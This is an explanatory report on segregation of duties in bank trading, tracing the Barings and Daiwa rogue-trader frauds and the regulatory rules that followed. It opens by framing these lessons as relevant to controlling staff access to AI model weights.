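# Segregation of duties in banking, rogue-trader losses, and control over who can move AI model weights

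## How a bank separates trading from checking

Segregation of duties is an internal control that divides the steps of a transaction among people so that no one can both carry it out and hide it. Banks rely on it heavily in trading, where a single employee can commit the bank to a very large sum in seconds. Between the 1990s and the 2020s, several banks lost heavily, and one collapsed, after employees traded without authority and concealed the results. AI developers have a related problem because some of their staff can access the files that make up a model. This report covers what banks learned from these cases and how much of it could help a developer decide who may move model weights.

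Model weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer and without any limits the developer places on its use. Copying the weights leaves the original in place, so the developer finds nothing missing.

At Barings, the British merchant bank that collapsed in 1995, one manager effectively controlled both the trading and the back office of a Singapore subsidiary, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995). At Société Générale in France, UBS in Switzerland and Macquarie in Australia, different people held those jobs, but the checking still failed. An AI developer that copied only a bank's organisation chart would therefore guard against the failure at Barings but not those at the other three banks.

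### The four functions

Auditors divide the work around any valuable asset into four functions: authorising a transaction, executing it or holding the asset (custody), recording it in the books, and reconciling the records. Reconciling means comparing two records of the same trades or cash that different people or firms keep.

*Segregation of Duties* (2019), a handbook for small local governments from the Office of the Washington State Auditor, illustrates this with four clerks. Robert takes cash from customers and carries it to the bank. Angela keeps the accounting records, Michael checks that each day's deposit reached the bank in full and on time, and Beth signs cheques and authorises transfers. If Robert pocketed a payment, he could not alter the accounting records to hide it, and Michael would find the deposit short.

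Four functions make six possible pairs, and each gives its holder a different opportunity.

| One person both… | What that person could do | What could still bring it to light |
|---|---|---|
| authorises and executes | approve their own trade or payment, past any limit | records that someone else keeps |
| authorises and records | order a payment to an accomplice and book it as an ordinary expense | a look at the supporting documents, since the books and the bank statement agree |
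| authorises and reconciles | approve an improper transaction, then pass over the mismatch it leaves | questions from whoever records it |
| holds the asset and records | take the asset and alter the books so that nothing looks missing | an independent comparison with an outside record |
| holds the asset and reconciles | take the asset and report that the records agree | a surprise count, or a second reconciliation by someone else |
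| records and reconciles | enter a false figure and clear the mismatch | little, but the person needs an accomplice to take anything |

A person who both holds an asset and keeps its records can most directly steal it and hide the theft. The Office of the Washington State Auditor warns, for instance, that a cashier who can also reduce a customer's balance can use that access to hide a stolen payment. Letting one person both record and reconcile transactions is less risky. In the handbook's example, Angela adjusts the ledger and reconciles the bank account, which is tolerable because she never handles the cash. The Federal Reserve's *Trading and Capital-Markets Activities Manual* (2006), written for bank examiners, sets a stricter standard for trading, under which whoever reconciles the accounts should be independent of whoever enters the transactions.

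The Basel Committee's *Principle 26* (2024), part of the international minimum standards for bank supervision, has supervisors look for separation between "committing the bank, paying away its funds, and accounting". It does not list reconciliation separately, but this report counts it as a fourth duty because reconciliation failed in several of the later cases.

### Futures, options and margin

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a later date. Traders usually close the position before that date with an opposite trade, and keep or pay the difference. Suppose a contract on a share index gains or loses $50 for each point the index moves, and a trader buys 100 contracts with the index at 4,000. The position is worth 100 × $50 × 4,000, or $20 million. If the index falls 20 points the next day, the bank loses 100 × $50 × 20, or $100,000.

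The Chicago Fed's *Clearing and Settlement of Exchange Traded Derivatives* (2009) explains that once two orders match, a clearing house becomes the seller to the buying side and the buyer to the selling side. The bank therefore has no claim on whoever sold the contracts. The clearing house deals only with approved firms, called clearing members, and a bank that is not a member trades through one (its clearer). The clearing house protects itself by collecting margin. Initial margin is a deposit, generally large enough to cover a one-day price move with 95 to 99 per cent confidence. Variation margin is each day's loss, payable in cash, which is $100,000 in the example. A demand for either is a margin call. Because the deposit is only a fraction of the $20 million, a trader can build a very large position with little money down.

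An option gives its buyer the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell an asset at a fixed price. The buyer pays a premium and can lose no more than that. The seller receives the premium immediately but carries all the liability afterwards, so the clearing house demands more collateral from the seller as the option gains value. A trader who needs cash can therefore raise some by selling options, but may later lose much more.

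Hedging means taking one position to offset the risk of another. *A Counterparty for Every Trade*, a teaching example from Futures Fundamentals, describes a trader who has cattle to sell and locks in his price by selling cattle futures now. Arbitrage means buying something in one market and selling it, or something nearly identical, in another where the price is slightly higher. Both leave the trader with two positions that roughly cancel. A manager who looks at the net position of a desk that trades this way may see a figure close to zero, even when the purchases and sales behind it total billions.

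A dishonest trader can exploit this by holding one half of the pair and inventing the other. A fictitious trade is an entry in a bank's systems for a trade that never took place, made to hide a real position, profit or loss. It can make a huge bet on the market look like routine arbitrage.

### Who handles the trade

The front office is the staff who trade. The middle office measures and checks traders' positions, risks and profits, and in some banks also helps them record trades. The back office confirms, settles and books the trades. Product control, usually part of the finance department, verifies each desk's daily profit and loss. The boundaries vary between banks, and the Federal Reserve uses "back office" broadly, to include accounting and risk management.

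A bank can separate its front, middle and back offices and still have them all report to one person. Allfirst, a Baltimore bank that belonged to Allied Irish Banks, had all three in its treasury department. Promontory Financial Group and Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz's *Report to the Boards of Allied Irish Banks* (2002) notes that the heads of the three offices reported to the treasurer, who was responsible both for profitable trading and for the controls on it. The Federal Reserve's *Overview of Risk Management in Trading Activities* had already set the standard in 1998 that risk managers should have reporting lines fully independent of the trading groups.

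### One futures trade, from order to reconciliation

If a trader with a limit of 100 of the same index contracts buys 300, he might enter a fictitious sale of 200 to hide the excess. The bank's books would then show a net purchase of 100, exactly his limit.

The order begins in the front office, where a trader should check his limits before he deals. The Federal Reserve expects anyone who wants to exceed a limit to first get at least oral approval from senior managers outside the trading area. This trader does not ask for approval. After the deal, he fills in a ticket with the details and the time. If he writes the ticket for the false sale in the afternoon but gives it a morning time, its place in the sequence of tickets may show that the time is false. This is one reason the Federal Reserve wants time stamps to match the serial order closely.

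Next, back-office staff book the trade. They verify the ticket, get any missing details and enter the trade, or check the entry if the trader has already made it. After that, the trader should take no part in the processing except to compare his own positions with the back office's records. Booking staff will notice an incomplete ticket or a price the market never reached, but they will probably miss a carefully forged ticket.

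Confirmation, in which the bank checks a trade's terms directly with the other party, is harder to fake. For a futures trade, the back office can get confirmation from the clearer, whose list for the day would show a purchase of 300 and no sale. The Federal Reserve describes how a trader could defeat a badly run process. He makes a real trade, mails the bank's confirmation to the other party and destroys the copies. He arranges for the reply to come to him and destroys that too, so nobody else at the bank knows the position exists. When he closes the position, he writes a ticket for the original trade and submits it with the ticket for the new one, so that the two cancel. The scheme fails if an independent department opens the incoming mail.

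A fictitious trade has no other party, so the department receives no confirmation. Staff find the trade only if they keep a list of the confirmations they are owed and chase the missing ones.

After a 20-point fall, the clearer then calls for $300,000 in variation margin, based on the 300 contracts it actually holds for the bank. The bank's own books imply a payment of $100,000. The back office should release the cash, since traders should not control margin payments, but the clerk will find the understated position only by comparing the two figures before paying.

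At the end of the day, product control revalues every position at prices that do not come from the trader. For futures this is easy, because the exchange publishes a closing price. This check would expose an invented price, but our trader invented a sale. Product control applies the correct price to both the real purchase, for a loss of $300,000, and the imaginary sale, for a gain of $200,000, and reports a loss of $100,000. The middle office also misses the fraud if it measures risk from the same books, because it finds a net position of 100 contracts, which is within the limit. Options that rarely trade leave more room for false prices, since their value depends on estimates, and the Federal Reserve lists heavy reliance on traders' own inputs as a common deficiency.

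Finally, the back office reconciles the bank's positions and cash with the clearer's statement. The bank's records show 300 bought and 200 sold, but the clearer's show only the 300 bought. This mismatch, called a break, should end the scheme, because the trader cannot edit the clearer's records.

A break is a mismatch between a bank's record of a trade and the other party's. Whether it exposes a false entry depends on who explains it. Honest banks have many breaks too, mostly from late entries and typing errors. The Federal Reserve wants staff to log discrepancies, a senior operations officer to review the log, and someone independent to investigate any significant difference in a confirmation. For small differences, it allows staff to give the trader a copy and let him resolve the matter with the other party, whom he probably speaks to every day. This is a sensible way to fix typing errors,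 but it also lets a dishonest trader explain his own false entry.

When two firms trade directly instead of on an exchange, there may be no statement from a clearing firm and no daily margin call. The back office then has to rely much more on confirming the trade with the counterparty.

### Before the act and after it

A preventive control stops an act before it happens, and a detective control finds it afterwards. In the futures example, only the limit check and the approval for exceeding it come before the trade. The other controls are detective, except that holding back a margin payment can stop cash from leaving the bank, which by then already owns the contracts.

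Under the US Government Accountability Office's *Federal Internal Control Standards*, managers at federal agencies consider preventive controls first, because these are generally the most cost-efficient, and add detective controls where a risk calls for them. The standards also tie the value of a detective control to how quickly someone corrects the problems it finds. Trading desks probably depend on later checks instead because prices move while a second person reads the order, and because a bank can usually trade out of a position it did not want, though the cost of doing so can grow each day that nobody notices.

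Least privilege and supervision by a manager resemble segregation of duties but serve a different purpose. Least privilege means giving each person no more access than the work requires. It would keep our trader out of the back office's systems, but he needs access to the market to do his job, and that is enough to buy 300 contracts. The Office of the Washington State Auditor suggests supervision by a manager for offices too small to divide the work, provided the reviewer understands the risks. In this example, a manager who reads only the net position would see nothing wrong.

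Two-person approval requires a second authorised person to agree before an action goes ahead. Some AI developers apply it to model weights and call it two-party or multi-party authorisation. It is preventive, unlike most checks on a trade. Like segregation of duties, it is weak against collusion, a risk that GAO concedes no division of work can fully remove. It also does not specify who keeps the records afterwards, so two traders could approve each other's orders and keep their own books while complying fully, with nobody independent checking either of them.

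## Barings and Daiwa, where traders kept their own records

At Barings Futures Singapore, a Barings subsidiary, Nick Leeson traded on the local exchange and also ran the office that settled and booked his trades. He hid losses from 1992 until February 1995, when the losses bankrupted the Barings group, which was more than 230 years old. At the New York branch of Daiwa, a large Japanese bank, Toshihide Iguchi traded US government bonds and also controlled the records of the bonds the branch held. He hid losses for 11 years. Internal auditors at Barings and government examiners at Daiwa had told managers to split the two jobs, but the managers at both banks did not do so.

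### How Leeson came to run both offices

Leeson joined Barings' securities arm in 1989 and worked mostly in its settlements department before he became a trader, according to Outlook's *Lessons From Leeson*, which draws on the Singapore government's inquiry. In early 1992 he applied to register as a dealer in Britain. The regulator found that he had falsely denied having unpaid court judgments against him, and Barings withdrew the application. Barings still posted him to Singapore that April, and did not tell the Singapore International Monetary Exchange (SIMEX) what had happened.

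Barings made Nick Leeson general manager, with authority to hire both traders and back-office staff. According to the Risk Glossary website, he soon passed the exam that allowed him to trade on the exchange, and his experience in operations made him head of the back office in practice. In a letter of 25 March 1992 about the appointment, which The Independent quoted, the regional head James Bax warned London that Barings was "in danger of setting up a structure which will subsequently prove disastrous".

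At first Leeson only executed orders for other Barings companies and their clients. In 1993 he also began trading for Barings itself, in an arbitrage business that the bank called switching. Futures on the Nikkei 225, an index of Japanese shares, traded in both Osaka and Singapore, and Leeson could exploit small differences between the two prices. He could do the same with Japanese interest-rate and government bond futures. Since every purchase should have had a matching sale, Barings set no limit on the total size of either side. He had no authority to sell options or to hold unmatched positions overnight.

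### Account 88888

On 3 July 1992 Leeson opened an account numbered 88888. The subsidiary's system listed it as an error account, used to hold trades that staff cannot immediately reconcile. Normally a compliance officer investigates each of these trades and senior staff receive reports on the account. SIMEX's system listed the same account as belonging to a client, Barings in London. Within about a week, Leeson had a systems consultant remove the account from the daily reports that Singapore sent to London, according to *Not Just One Man*, a case study that quotes at length from the British inquiry. *Errors that let Leeson ruin bank* (Gleeson and Eisenhammer, 1995), citing the administrators' documents, reports that he also told his staff to shred one paper copy of the account's records and give him the other. He overlooked a separate file of margin figures, which still went to London with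 account 88888 in it.

Leeson used account 88888 to hold his unauthorised positions and to make his authorised business look profitable. He did the latter through cross trades, in which one member of the exchange acts for both buyer and seller. SIMEX allowed these at the market price, provided the member first called out the price three times and nobody else took it. Leeson crossed trades between account 88888 and the switching accounts, then told the settlements staff to change the prices in the subsidiary's books.

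On 20 January 1995, for example, Leeson bought 6,984 Nikkei contracts for account 88888 from a switching account at 18,950, but the books recorded them at an average of 19,019, which was 69 points higher. A SIMEX contract gained or lost ¥500 for each point, so the change moved 6,984 × 69 × ¥500, or about ¥240 million, into the switching account as profit and left an equal loss in account 88888. Staff also split the trade into several smaller ones at different prices, so that Barings' Tokyo office would think he had dealt at intervals during the day, as an arbitrageur would. Five trades of this kind between 20 and 26 January moved a net ¥2.2 billion. At other times Leeson entered fictitious trades between the accounts without using the exchange.

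Comparing these entries with SIMEX's record of the day's prices would have revealed a mismatch on every line. The back office was responsible for that comparison, and Leeson himself signed off its reconciliations with SIMEX.

He also needed account 88888 to show a zero balance at the end of a month or a year, when someone was likely to look. Maitland Chambers' *Barings Plc (In Liquidation) v Coopers & Lybrand (2003)*, a summary of the High Court's judgment in a suit against the subsidiary's former auditors, lists his methods. In September 1992 he arranged for London to send a payment that arrived on 1 October, and credited it to the account as if it had arrived on 30 September. He did the same in December. From February 1993 he had staff make false entries at most month ends to cancel the balance, then reverse them the next day. At the end of 1993 he used money from selling options, and at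 the end of 1994 he invented an option trade.

The court held that Deloitte & Touche, the auditors for 1992 and 1993, could reasonably assume that an account with a zero balance held no open positions. But it found them negligent for accepting the September payment without investigating further. Leeson could enter any date in the books, but the money had reached the subsidiary's bank account on 1 October.

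### Paying for the losses

Leeson still had to pay SIMEX its margin in cash. At first he used surplus margin from customers, because SIMEX required the subsidiary to collect more from them than it had to deposit with the exchange. He also sold options and collected the premiums. By early 1994 these sources no longer covered his losses, and he began asking London for dollars without linking the requests to particular customers.

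From November 1994 the requests were usually for a round sum, split equally between clients' positions and Barings' own. Two unrelated sets of trades would hardly ever need the same amount of margin, and the British inquiry thought it "beyond all possibility" that they could do so on most days. In February 1995 Tony Railton, a senior settlements clerk from London, discovered that a clerk in Singapore was making up the individual amounts to fit the total the office needed each day.

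The hidden loss grew slowly at first, while Leeson reported rising profits. The figures below come from *Not Just One Man*, which takes them from the British inquiry. The 1992 loss is the difference between the paper's figures for 1993.

| Period | Profit Leeson reported | Actual loss | Total hidden loss at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | none given | £2 million | £2 million |
| 1993 | £8.8 million | £21 million | £23 million |
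| 1994 | £28.5 million | £185 million | £208 million |
| 1 January to 27 February 1995 | £18.6 million | £619 million | £827 million |

Closing the remaining positions brought the total loss to £927 million, as the Reserve Bank of Australia reported. The group's recorded capital was about £350 million.

### Why the last two months were fatal

At the end of 1994 the hidden loss was still smaller than the group's capital, and Barings might have survived if someone had found it then. Barings lost three quarters of the £827 million total in the next eight weeks.

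Leeson had been selling straddles. A straddle combines an option to buy with an option to sell at the same price. The seller keeps both premiums if the market stays near that price but loses money if it moves far in either direction. Most of Leeson's straddles had prices between 18,500 and 20,000, so he needed the Nikkei to stay roughly where it was. On 17 January 1995 an earthquake struck Kobe, Japan. The Nikkei fell from 19,350 that day to 18,950 by the end of the week.

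Leeson bought 10,814 futures contracts on 20 January alone, although a trader who wanted to protect those options would have sold futures. He may have thought the market had overreacted, or hoped to push the index back up. The index fell 1,000 points the next trading day, but he kept buying, and by 22 February he held 60,846 contracts. At ¥500 a point, each further fall of 1,000 points would cost about ¥30 billion, or nearly £200 million, which was more than half the group's capital. He had also bet that Japanese government bonds would fall, but they rose.

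Leeson lost most of the money in the final two weeks. The Reserve Bank of Australia notes that at one point in early February he had won back everything he had lost since the start of the year. All his markets then moved against him, and about a quarter of the eventual gross loss came in a single day. A few weeks before the collapse, even an honest monthly check could have shown a position that Barings could survive.

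Barings ran out of cash before it knew what its transfers to Singapore were funding. It had sent $354 million by the end of 1994 and sent another $835 million in January and February 1995. Leeson fled on 23 February, the group went into administration three days later, and the Dutch bank ING bought it for £1.

### What other people at Barings could see

In August 1994 Barings' internal auditors reviewed the Singapore office and called Leeson's control of both trading and the back office "an excessive concentration of powers". They recommended that he give up four duties: supervising the back-office team, signing cheques, and signing off the SIMEX and bank reconciliations. He would have continued to trade, but others would have handled the recording and reconciling. Simon Jones, the regional operations manager, told the auditors that Leeson would stop performing these duties "with immediate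 effect", but Leeson never stopped.

Explaining the delay in court, Jones later testified that the final report had arrived on 1 November in a confidential envelope addressed to a manager who was away, and that Peter Norris, the investment bank's chief executive, had told him to concentrate on problems in New York. According to The Independent's *I should have stopped Leeson, admits Barings director*, the judge asked why Jones had not simply sent Leeson the report and told him to get on with it. Senior managers had also decided that Singapore did not have enough work for a full-time treasury and risk manager.

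The profits should have raised suspicion even without an audit. Arbitrage between two open exchanges carries little risk, and competition usually keeps the gains small. Yet Leeson's business at one point brought in more than 60 per cent of Barings' worldwide derivatives revenue. Peter Baring, the chairman, told the inquiry that he had found the earnings "pleasantly surprising". Larger rivals could trade the same contracts, but nobody at Barings found out why they were not earning as much. Senior managers assumed that most of the profit came from Nikkei futures, but the reported figures for 1994 were $7.4 million from Nikkei futures and $37.5 million from government bond futures.

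The demands for cash were harder to reconcile with the story. Since the two sides of an arbitrage roughly cancel, switching should have needed large deposits but not a steady outflow. If the money was for clients, Barings was lending them very large sums. The Chancellor of the Exchequer, Kenneth Clarke, told Parliament in July 1995 that the bank had apparently lent clients more than £300 million against about £31 million of collateral, and that its credit committee had never formally reviewed the loans (Hansard, 1995). The Singapore subsidiary had only one outside client of its own.

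In London, Hawes, the group treasurer, distrusted the equal split but blamed it on poor bookkeeping. David Hughes, who managed the treasury department, recalled that staff had said "this cannot be right". They could have used SIMEX's formula to calculate the margin themselves and found that Leeson was asking for far more than the exchange required, but they didn't, and they kept paying. Gleeson and Eisenhammer reported that the amount Barings could not reconcile rose from £22 million at the end of 1993 to £306 million on 24 February 1995.

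On 11 January SIMEX wrote to the subsidiary about a margin shortfall of some $116 million in account 88888, and about signs that Barings was financing a customer's margin, which the exchange's rules prohibited. SIMEX also objected that nobody at the subsidiary could explain the problem while Leeson was away. Jones let Leeson draft the reply, and operational heads in London never received a copy of the letter. On 27 January the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, passed on market rumours that Barings could not meet its margin calls. Managers took comfort in believing that the positions were hedged.

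That same month the auditors for 1994, Coopers & Lybrand, found a gap of ¥7.8 billion, about $83 million, in the Singapore accounts. Leeson told them that an American firm, Spear, Leeds & Kellogg, owed the money for an option deal he had arranged, and he gave them forged papers as proof. In London, Norris called it an "operational error" (Eisenhammer 1995, *Barings was warned twice about disaster two warnings of disaster*). Either explanation called for an investigation, because Leeson had either made a trade he had no authority to make or sent a large sum to the wrong firm.

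Leeson had several bosses and each believed another was in charge, which was part of the trouble. Barings had a matrix structure, in which staff abroad answered both to local managers and to the head of their product. Bax thought Leeson answered to London for both trading and settlement. Jones saw his own role as administrative. Mary Walz, who ran equity derivatives from London, believed that Fernando Gueler in Tokyo supervised Leeson day to day. Gueler recalled hearing in October 1994 that Leeson would now report to London, and assumed this meant Walz.

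### Where the British and Singapore inquiries differ

Two official inquiries examined the collapse. The first was British, and the Board of Banking Supervision published its *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* in July 1995. The board found that Leeson had concealed unauthorised trading and that "serious failures of controls and managerial confusion", in Clarke's summary, had kept anyone from noticing. Leeson declined to cooperate, legal obstacles kept some documents in Singapore, and the board could not determine his motives or whether he had acted alone.

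The Singapore inspectors, Michael Lim and Nicky Tan of the accountants Price Waterhouse, went further in their October report. They accused Norris and Bax of playing down the ¥7.8 billion gap and discouraging an independent investigation, according to The Independent's *Cover-up sealed the fate of Barings*. Witnesses told them that Norris had met Leeson privately for 60 to 90 minutes on 16 February. Norris first denied the meeting, then said it had lasted three to five minutes. Both executives denied any cover-up, but the inspectors did not believe them.

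The inspectors also rejected the defence that managers had known nothing of account 88888. They concluded that the managers could have stayed ignorant "only if they had persistently shut themselves from the truth". Their best evidence was that staff working from incomplete documents found the account within hours of Leeson's flight being discovered. This shows how easily Barings could have found the account, but not that any executive knew of it earlier. The inspectors could only conjecture about Norris's motive, suggesting that he did not want to reveal losses far larger than those that had preceded his predecessor's departure. Singapore later decided not to prosecute Bax or Jones, as the South China Morning Post's *Bax escapes Barings prosecution* reported.

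The British and Singapore reports also differed over the regulators. The British board criticised the Bank of England for an informal concession that let Barings exceed the normal limit on large exposures, but held the bank's own management responsible for the collapse. The Singapore inspectors accused the Bank of England of obstructing their work and failing to enforce its limits. They also found SIMEX negligent for accepting Barings' assurances, but did not mention the Monetary Authority, Singapore's central bank. In the House of Lords, the Labour peer Lord Eatwell argued that it took failures by Leeson, the management and the Bank of England to destroy Barings (also in Hansard, 1995). He was arguing for reform of bank supervision, and he interpreted the board's findings more harshly than the government did.

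Both inquiries, however, treated Leeson's double role as a serious weakness that managers had known about and left in place.

### Iguchi and the bonds at Bankers Trust

Iguchi, like Leeson, came from the administrative side. He joined Daiwa's New York branch as a clerk in 1976, volunteered to trade in 1984 and became head of its US Treasury bond operations in 1986, according to *Daiwa Bank Time-Line*. He remained responsible for trade accounting after he began trading.

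In 1984 he lost $200,000. According to The Independent's *Rogue trader's illicit deals cost Japanese bank pounds 700m*, he tried to recover the money by selling other securities that the bank held, and concealed the sales by hiding trade confirmations and forging statements. He sold more securities to cover further losses. GAO's *Foreign Banks* (1997) attributes his success during 11 years of illegal trading in part to the branch's failure to separate trading from electronic transfers of funds.

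Another New York bank, Bankers Trust, held the securities in custody. Iguchi repeatedly sold some of them without authority, but the statements he gave Daiwa still included them. One statement put the holdings at $4.6 billion at the end of July 1995. Bankers Trust put them at $3.5 billion when Daiwa finally asked it directly, as The Independent reported, so Daiwa had lost $1.1 billion.

Iguchi probably hid his losses for so much longer than Leeson because he did not have to ask head office for money. Leeson had margin calls to meet, so his requests grew until they exceeded his employer's capital. Iguchi raised cash by selling bonds already in the account. As long as nobody else compared his statements with those of Bankers Trust, his losses could grow without anyone in Osaka having to approve a request for funds.

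Daiwa's controls did not expose him. He confessed in a letter that reached the bank's president, Akira Fujita, in late July 1995. After dismissing him, Fujita told reporters, "He created a system where he was in charge of everything," according to Inter Press Service.

Daiwa did not inform the Federal Reserve until 18 September. According to American Banker's *Daiwa Said to Cover Up $1B Trading Loss*, US prosecutors alleged that its executives spent the intervening weeks discussing with Iguchi how to keep regulators from finding out, and that the first suggestion of a cover-up came on the day the letter arrived. One executive allegedly told Iguchi to erase the computer disk that held his confession.

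Regulators punished the bank mainly for this deception. *In the Matter of The Daiwa Bank, Limited* (1995), an order the Federal Reserve issued jointly with New York State on 2 October, records Daiwa's acknowledgement of the loss of about $1.1 billion. In November federal and state agencies ordered Daiwa to close its entire US business by 2 February 1996, and prosecutors charged it with conspiring to defraud the Federal Reserve. Iguchi had already pleaded guilty. The bank called itself the only victim and did not contest the closure. Daiwa, unlike Barings, was large enough to absorb its trading loss, but it lost its American operations because of how its managers responded.

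### Would separation alone have prevented the losses?

Real separation would probably have stopped both frauds early. A reporting line on paper, or a second office, would not have been enough.

If Barings had put the Singapore back office under someone who answered to London in July 1992, Leeson could not have ordered the staff to change prices after a trade or clear the balance at each month end. The person in charge would have received SIMEX's statements, which listed the positions in account 88888, and would have seen that London's payment arrived on 1 October. Leeson could still have traded without authority for a while, because these checks happen only after a trade. But the hidden loss was only £2 million at the end of 1992, and he would have struggled to hide it for another two years.

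The High Court gave less weight to the double role. It found that small brokers in Singapore usually had one person in charge of both offices, and that this increased the risk of unauthorised trading only minimally. The judge was assessing what outside auditors should have suspected in 1992 and 1993, not what allowed Leeson to continue. Still, if the arrangement was common, most of the firms that used it presumably did not collapse, so something else had to go wrong as well.

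The problem at Barings was the management, and London is the best evidence for it. The treasury and settlements staff there did not trade or work for Leeson, yet they doubted his figures for months and still sent the money. A new back-office head in Singapore who behaved as they did would have changed little. One who reported to Leeson as general manager might have changed nothing, since the Singapore inspectors found that his staff did as he told them. London could also have caught him while he still ran both the front and back offices, by refusing any payment request it could not match to a position.

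The High Court held that by the end of April 1994 Barings' own failings had overtaken the auditors' negligence as the effective cause of the losses, because Barings was financing the fraud from London and should have investigated. In an earlier case, a judge disqualified three Barings directors from running companies for four to six years. According to the University of Zurich's *Directors’ Duties*, he did so because they had left Leeson in control of both the front and back offices, had never objectively assessed his activities despite the unusual profits, and had not challenged his requests for funds. Only the first reason relates to segregation of duties.

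Daiwa is a stronger case for separation, because Iguchi's scheme depended on one document, the account statements from Bankers Trust. If someone else had received them directly from the bank, the first unauthorised sale should have appeared as a missing bond, when the loss was about $200,000. US regulators ordered Daiwa to tighten its controls in November 1992 and again a year later, and examiners told managers that Iguchi should not both trade and account for his trades. But the examiners did not focus on the possibility that he was already using the double role to hide something. Alan Greenspan, the Federal Reserve's chairman, later admitted that "some clues were missed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Banking & Finance* (1995).

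Daiwa's managers allegedly responded by faking the separation. According to The Independent, when examiners were due at the downtown office, the managers sent the traders to the bank's midtown premises and disguised the trading floor as a store room, then brought everyone back after the examiners left. The examiners were checking where people sat. They would have learned much more by asking Bankers Trust directly what it held, and Daiwa's managers could not have faked that answer.

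## The first rules requiring separation, 1995 to 2001

Managers at Barings and Daiwa had ignored advice to divide the trader's two jobs. Over the next six years, regulators in several countries turned that advice into written standards for all the banks they supervised. The standards varied widely. German banks had to separate trading from settlement up to the management board, while the main American guidance of 1996 focused on keeping certain employees away from their desks for two weeks.

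### Five lessons from Barings

The Board of Banking Supervision ended its report on Barings with five lessons for bank managers, which the Reserve Bank of Australia listed that November. Managers have a duty to fully understand the businesses they run. They must make clear who is responsible for each one. The third lesson was that "clear segregation of duties is fundamental to any effective control system." Every business also needs proper controls, including independent risk management. Finally, when internal auditors report a serious weakness, top managers and the audit committee must make sure it is fixed quickly.

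Only the third lesson concerns how a bank divides its work. The others are mostly about people who could have discovered what Leeson was doing but did not. This fits the board's view that the collapse came mainly from individuals failing to do their jobs properly, and that the business in Singapore was not too complex for them to understand.

On the day the report came out, Lord Ezra asked in the House of Lords whether such a long document was needed to show that managers should understand their own business. According to Hansard, he also asked whether the board would report again on what banks were doing about it. That was a fair question, because Barings' internal auditors had given much the same advice in 1994 and nobody had carried it out.

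The board separately advised the Bank of England to learn more about the non-bank businesses inside banking groups, make more use of banks' internal audits and regularly meet the chairmen of the major banks' audit committees. The Bank accepted all of this advice. These steps might have helped a great deal at Barings, where the internal auditors had described Leeson's double role in writing six months before the collapse. Coopers & Lybrand in Singapore, the subsidiary's outside auditors for 1994, however, considered its controls satisfactory.

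The board was less enthusiastic about sending in examiners, as American supervisors do, arguing that nobody had shown the benefits of doing this extensively. Daiwa's loss, which American examiners had failed to find, became public two months later. But the British approach of relying on what managers and auditors reported had also missed the losses at Barings.

The Reserve Bank of Australia also concluded that regular statistical returns could not be expected to give supervisors much warning, since Barings lost about a quarter of its total loss in one day. It thought supervisors would do better to look at how a bank measures and controls its risks. Most of the rules that followed took this approach, and dealt more with how a bank organises its staff than with what it holds.

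### The Basel framework of 1998

In September 1998 the Basel Committee, then made up of central banks and supervisors from 12 countries, published 13 principles for internal control in its *Framework for Internal Control Systems in Banking Organisations*. It had circulated a draft in January. The committee's earlier guidance had usually dealt with controls in one area, such as derivatives, but the framework covers everything a bank does.

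The sixth principle is about segregation. A bank should divide duties appropriately and avoid giving anyone conflicting responsibilities. Where conflicts could still arise, it should identify them, reduce them as far as it can and have someone independent watch them. The committee's leading example is one person in charge of both the front and back offices of a trading business, as Leeson was. It also warns about one person having responsibility, without suitable controls, for:

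- approving a payment and making it
- customers' accounts and the bank's own
- transactions in both the trading book (positions the bank holds to trade) and the banking book (loans and other long-term holdings)
- informally telling customers about their positions while selling to them
- judging whether a loan's paperwork is adequate and monitoring the borrower afterwards

The second of these also applied at Barings, where Leeson used customers' surplus margin to support his own positions.

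The committee based the framework on what its members had learned from problem banks in their own countries. It sorted the failures into five groups: weak oversight by managers, poor assessment of risk, missing or broken controls, bad communication between levels of management, and ineffective auditing. The third group covers segregation of duties, approvals and reconciliations. Roger Cole of the Federal Reserve, who co-chaired the group that wrote the paper, said that several major banks could have avoided their problems if they had had effective controls, according to the Basel Committee's *The Basle Committee Issues a Framework for Internal Control Systems in Banking Organisations* (1998).

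That is probably true, but a collection of failures cannot show how much protection any single control provides, because it leaves out the firms that had the same weaknesses and lost nothing. Those firms presumably include most small Singapore brokers.

The Basel Committee recommended that supervisors use the principles when assessing banks, and told banks to treat them as an indication of what supervisors would expect. Its papers are not law, and it cannot inspect or fine banks itself, but its members can. Often the same people wrote the framework and later applied it. William McDonough, for example, chaired the committee while he was president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

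Countries outside the committee also adopted the 1998 paper. *Basel Committee* (2007), part of the Central Bank of Bahrain's rulebook for banks, calls it the first internationally accepted framework for judging internal controls. The Basel Committee still lists the paper as a reference document in the core principles that took effect in April 2024.

### Four national approaches

The national rules differed in whom they separated and how far up the bank the separation had to go.

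| Rule | Who must be separate | How high up | What a small bank could do | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1995 | traders from the staff who settle and control trades, keep the accounts and monitor risk | up to and including the management board | relax the board-level split if its trading carried little risk | internal auditors, then outside auditors |
| United States, 1996 | no new separation; staff in sensitive positions must be absent for two weeks | any level, after an assessment covering all employees | rotate assignments continuously instead | the bank's internal auditors |
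| France, 1997 | staff who commit the bank from those who validate and settle transactions or monitor risk | a "sufficiently high" level, or another arrangement that kept the functions apart | let its top executives coordinate internal control themselves | the supervisor, through annual reports and inspections |
| Britain, 2001 | front office from back office, so that nobody can start, process and control a transaction | no fixed level | separate duties only as far as its size and business allowed | the regulator, or experts it required the bank to hire |

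Germany's banking supervisor issued its minimum requirements for trading on 23 October 1995, eight months after Barings failed. Under these rules, the board member responsible for trading could not also be responsible for settlement. A settlement clerk who distrusted a trader's explanation could therefore raise the matter with managers who did not report to the trader's boss. The duties that the rules gave to staff independent of trading included confirming trades and checking that prices were in line with the market.

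At Barings, this would have given a new head of settlements in Singapore someone other than Leeson to turn to, but it would have changed nothing in London, where the treasury staff were already independent of him.

The board-level requirement was hard on small banks, which might have only two or three executives. The Bundesbank's *Minimum requirements for risk management* (2005) is an English text of the rules that absorbed the 1995 requirements. It keeps the separation but lets a bank drop it at board level if its trading is immaterial in terms of risk. The exemption relies on banks judging their own risk correctly, and Barings had considered Leeson's switching business nearly riskless.

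France's 1990 rule on internal control had only five articles. Regulation 97-02, which replaced it, had 49 (Revue Banque, *Organisation*, 2005). The regulators adopted it on 21 February 1997 after months of intense consultation with the banking industry, and it applied from 1 October, according to the Commission bancaire (1997), the French banking supervisor.

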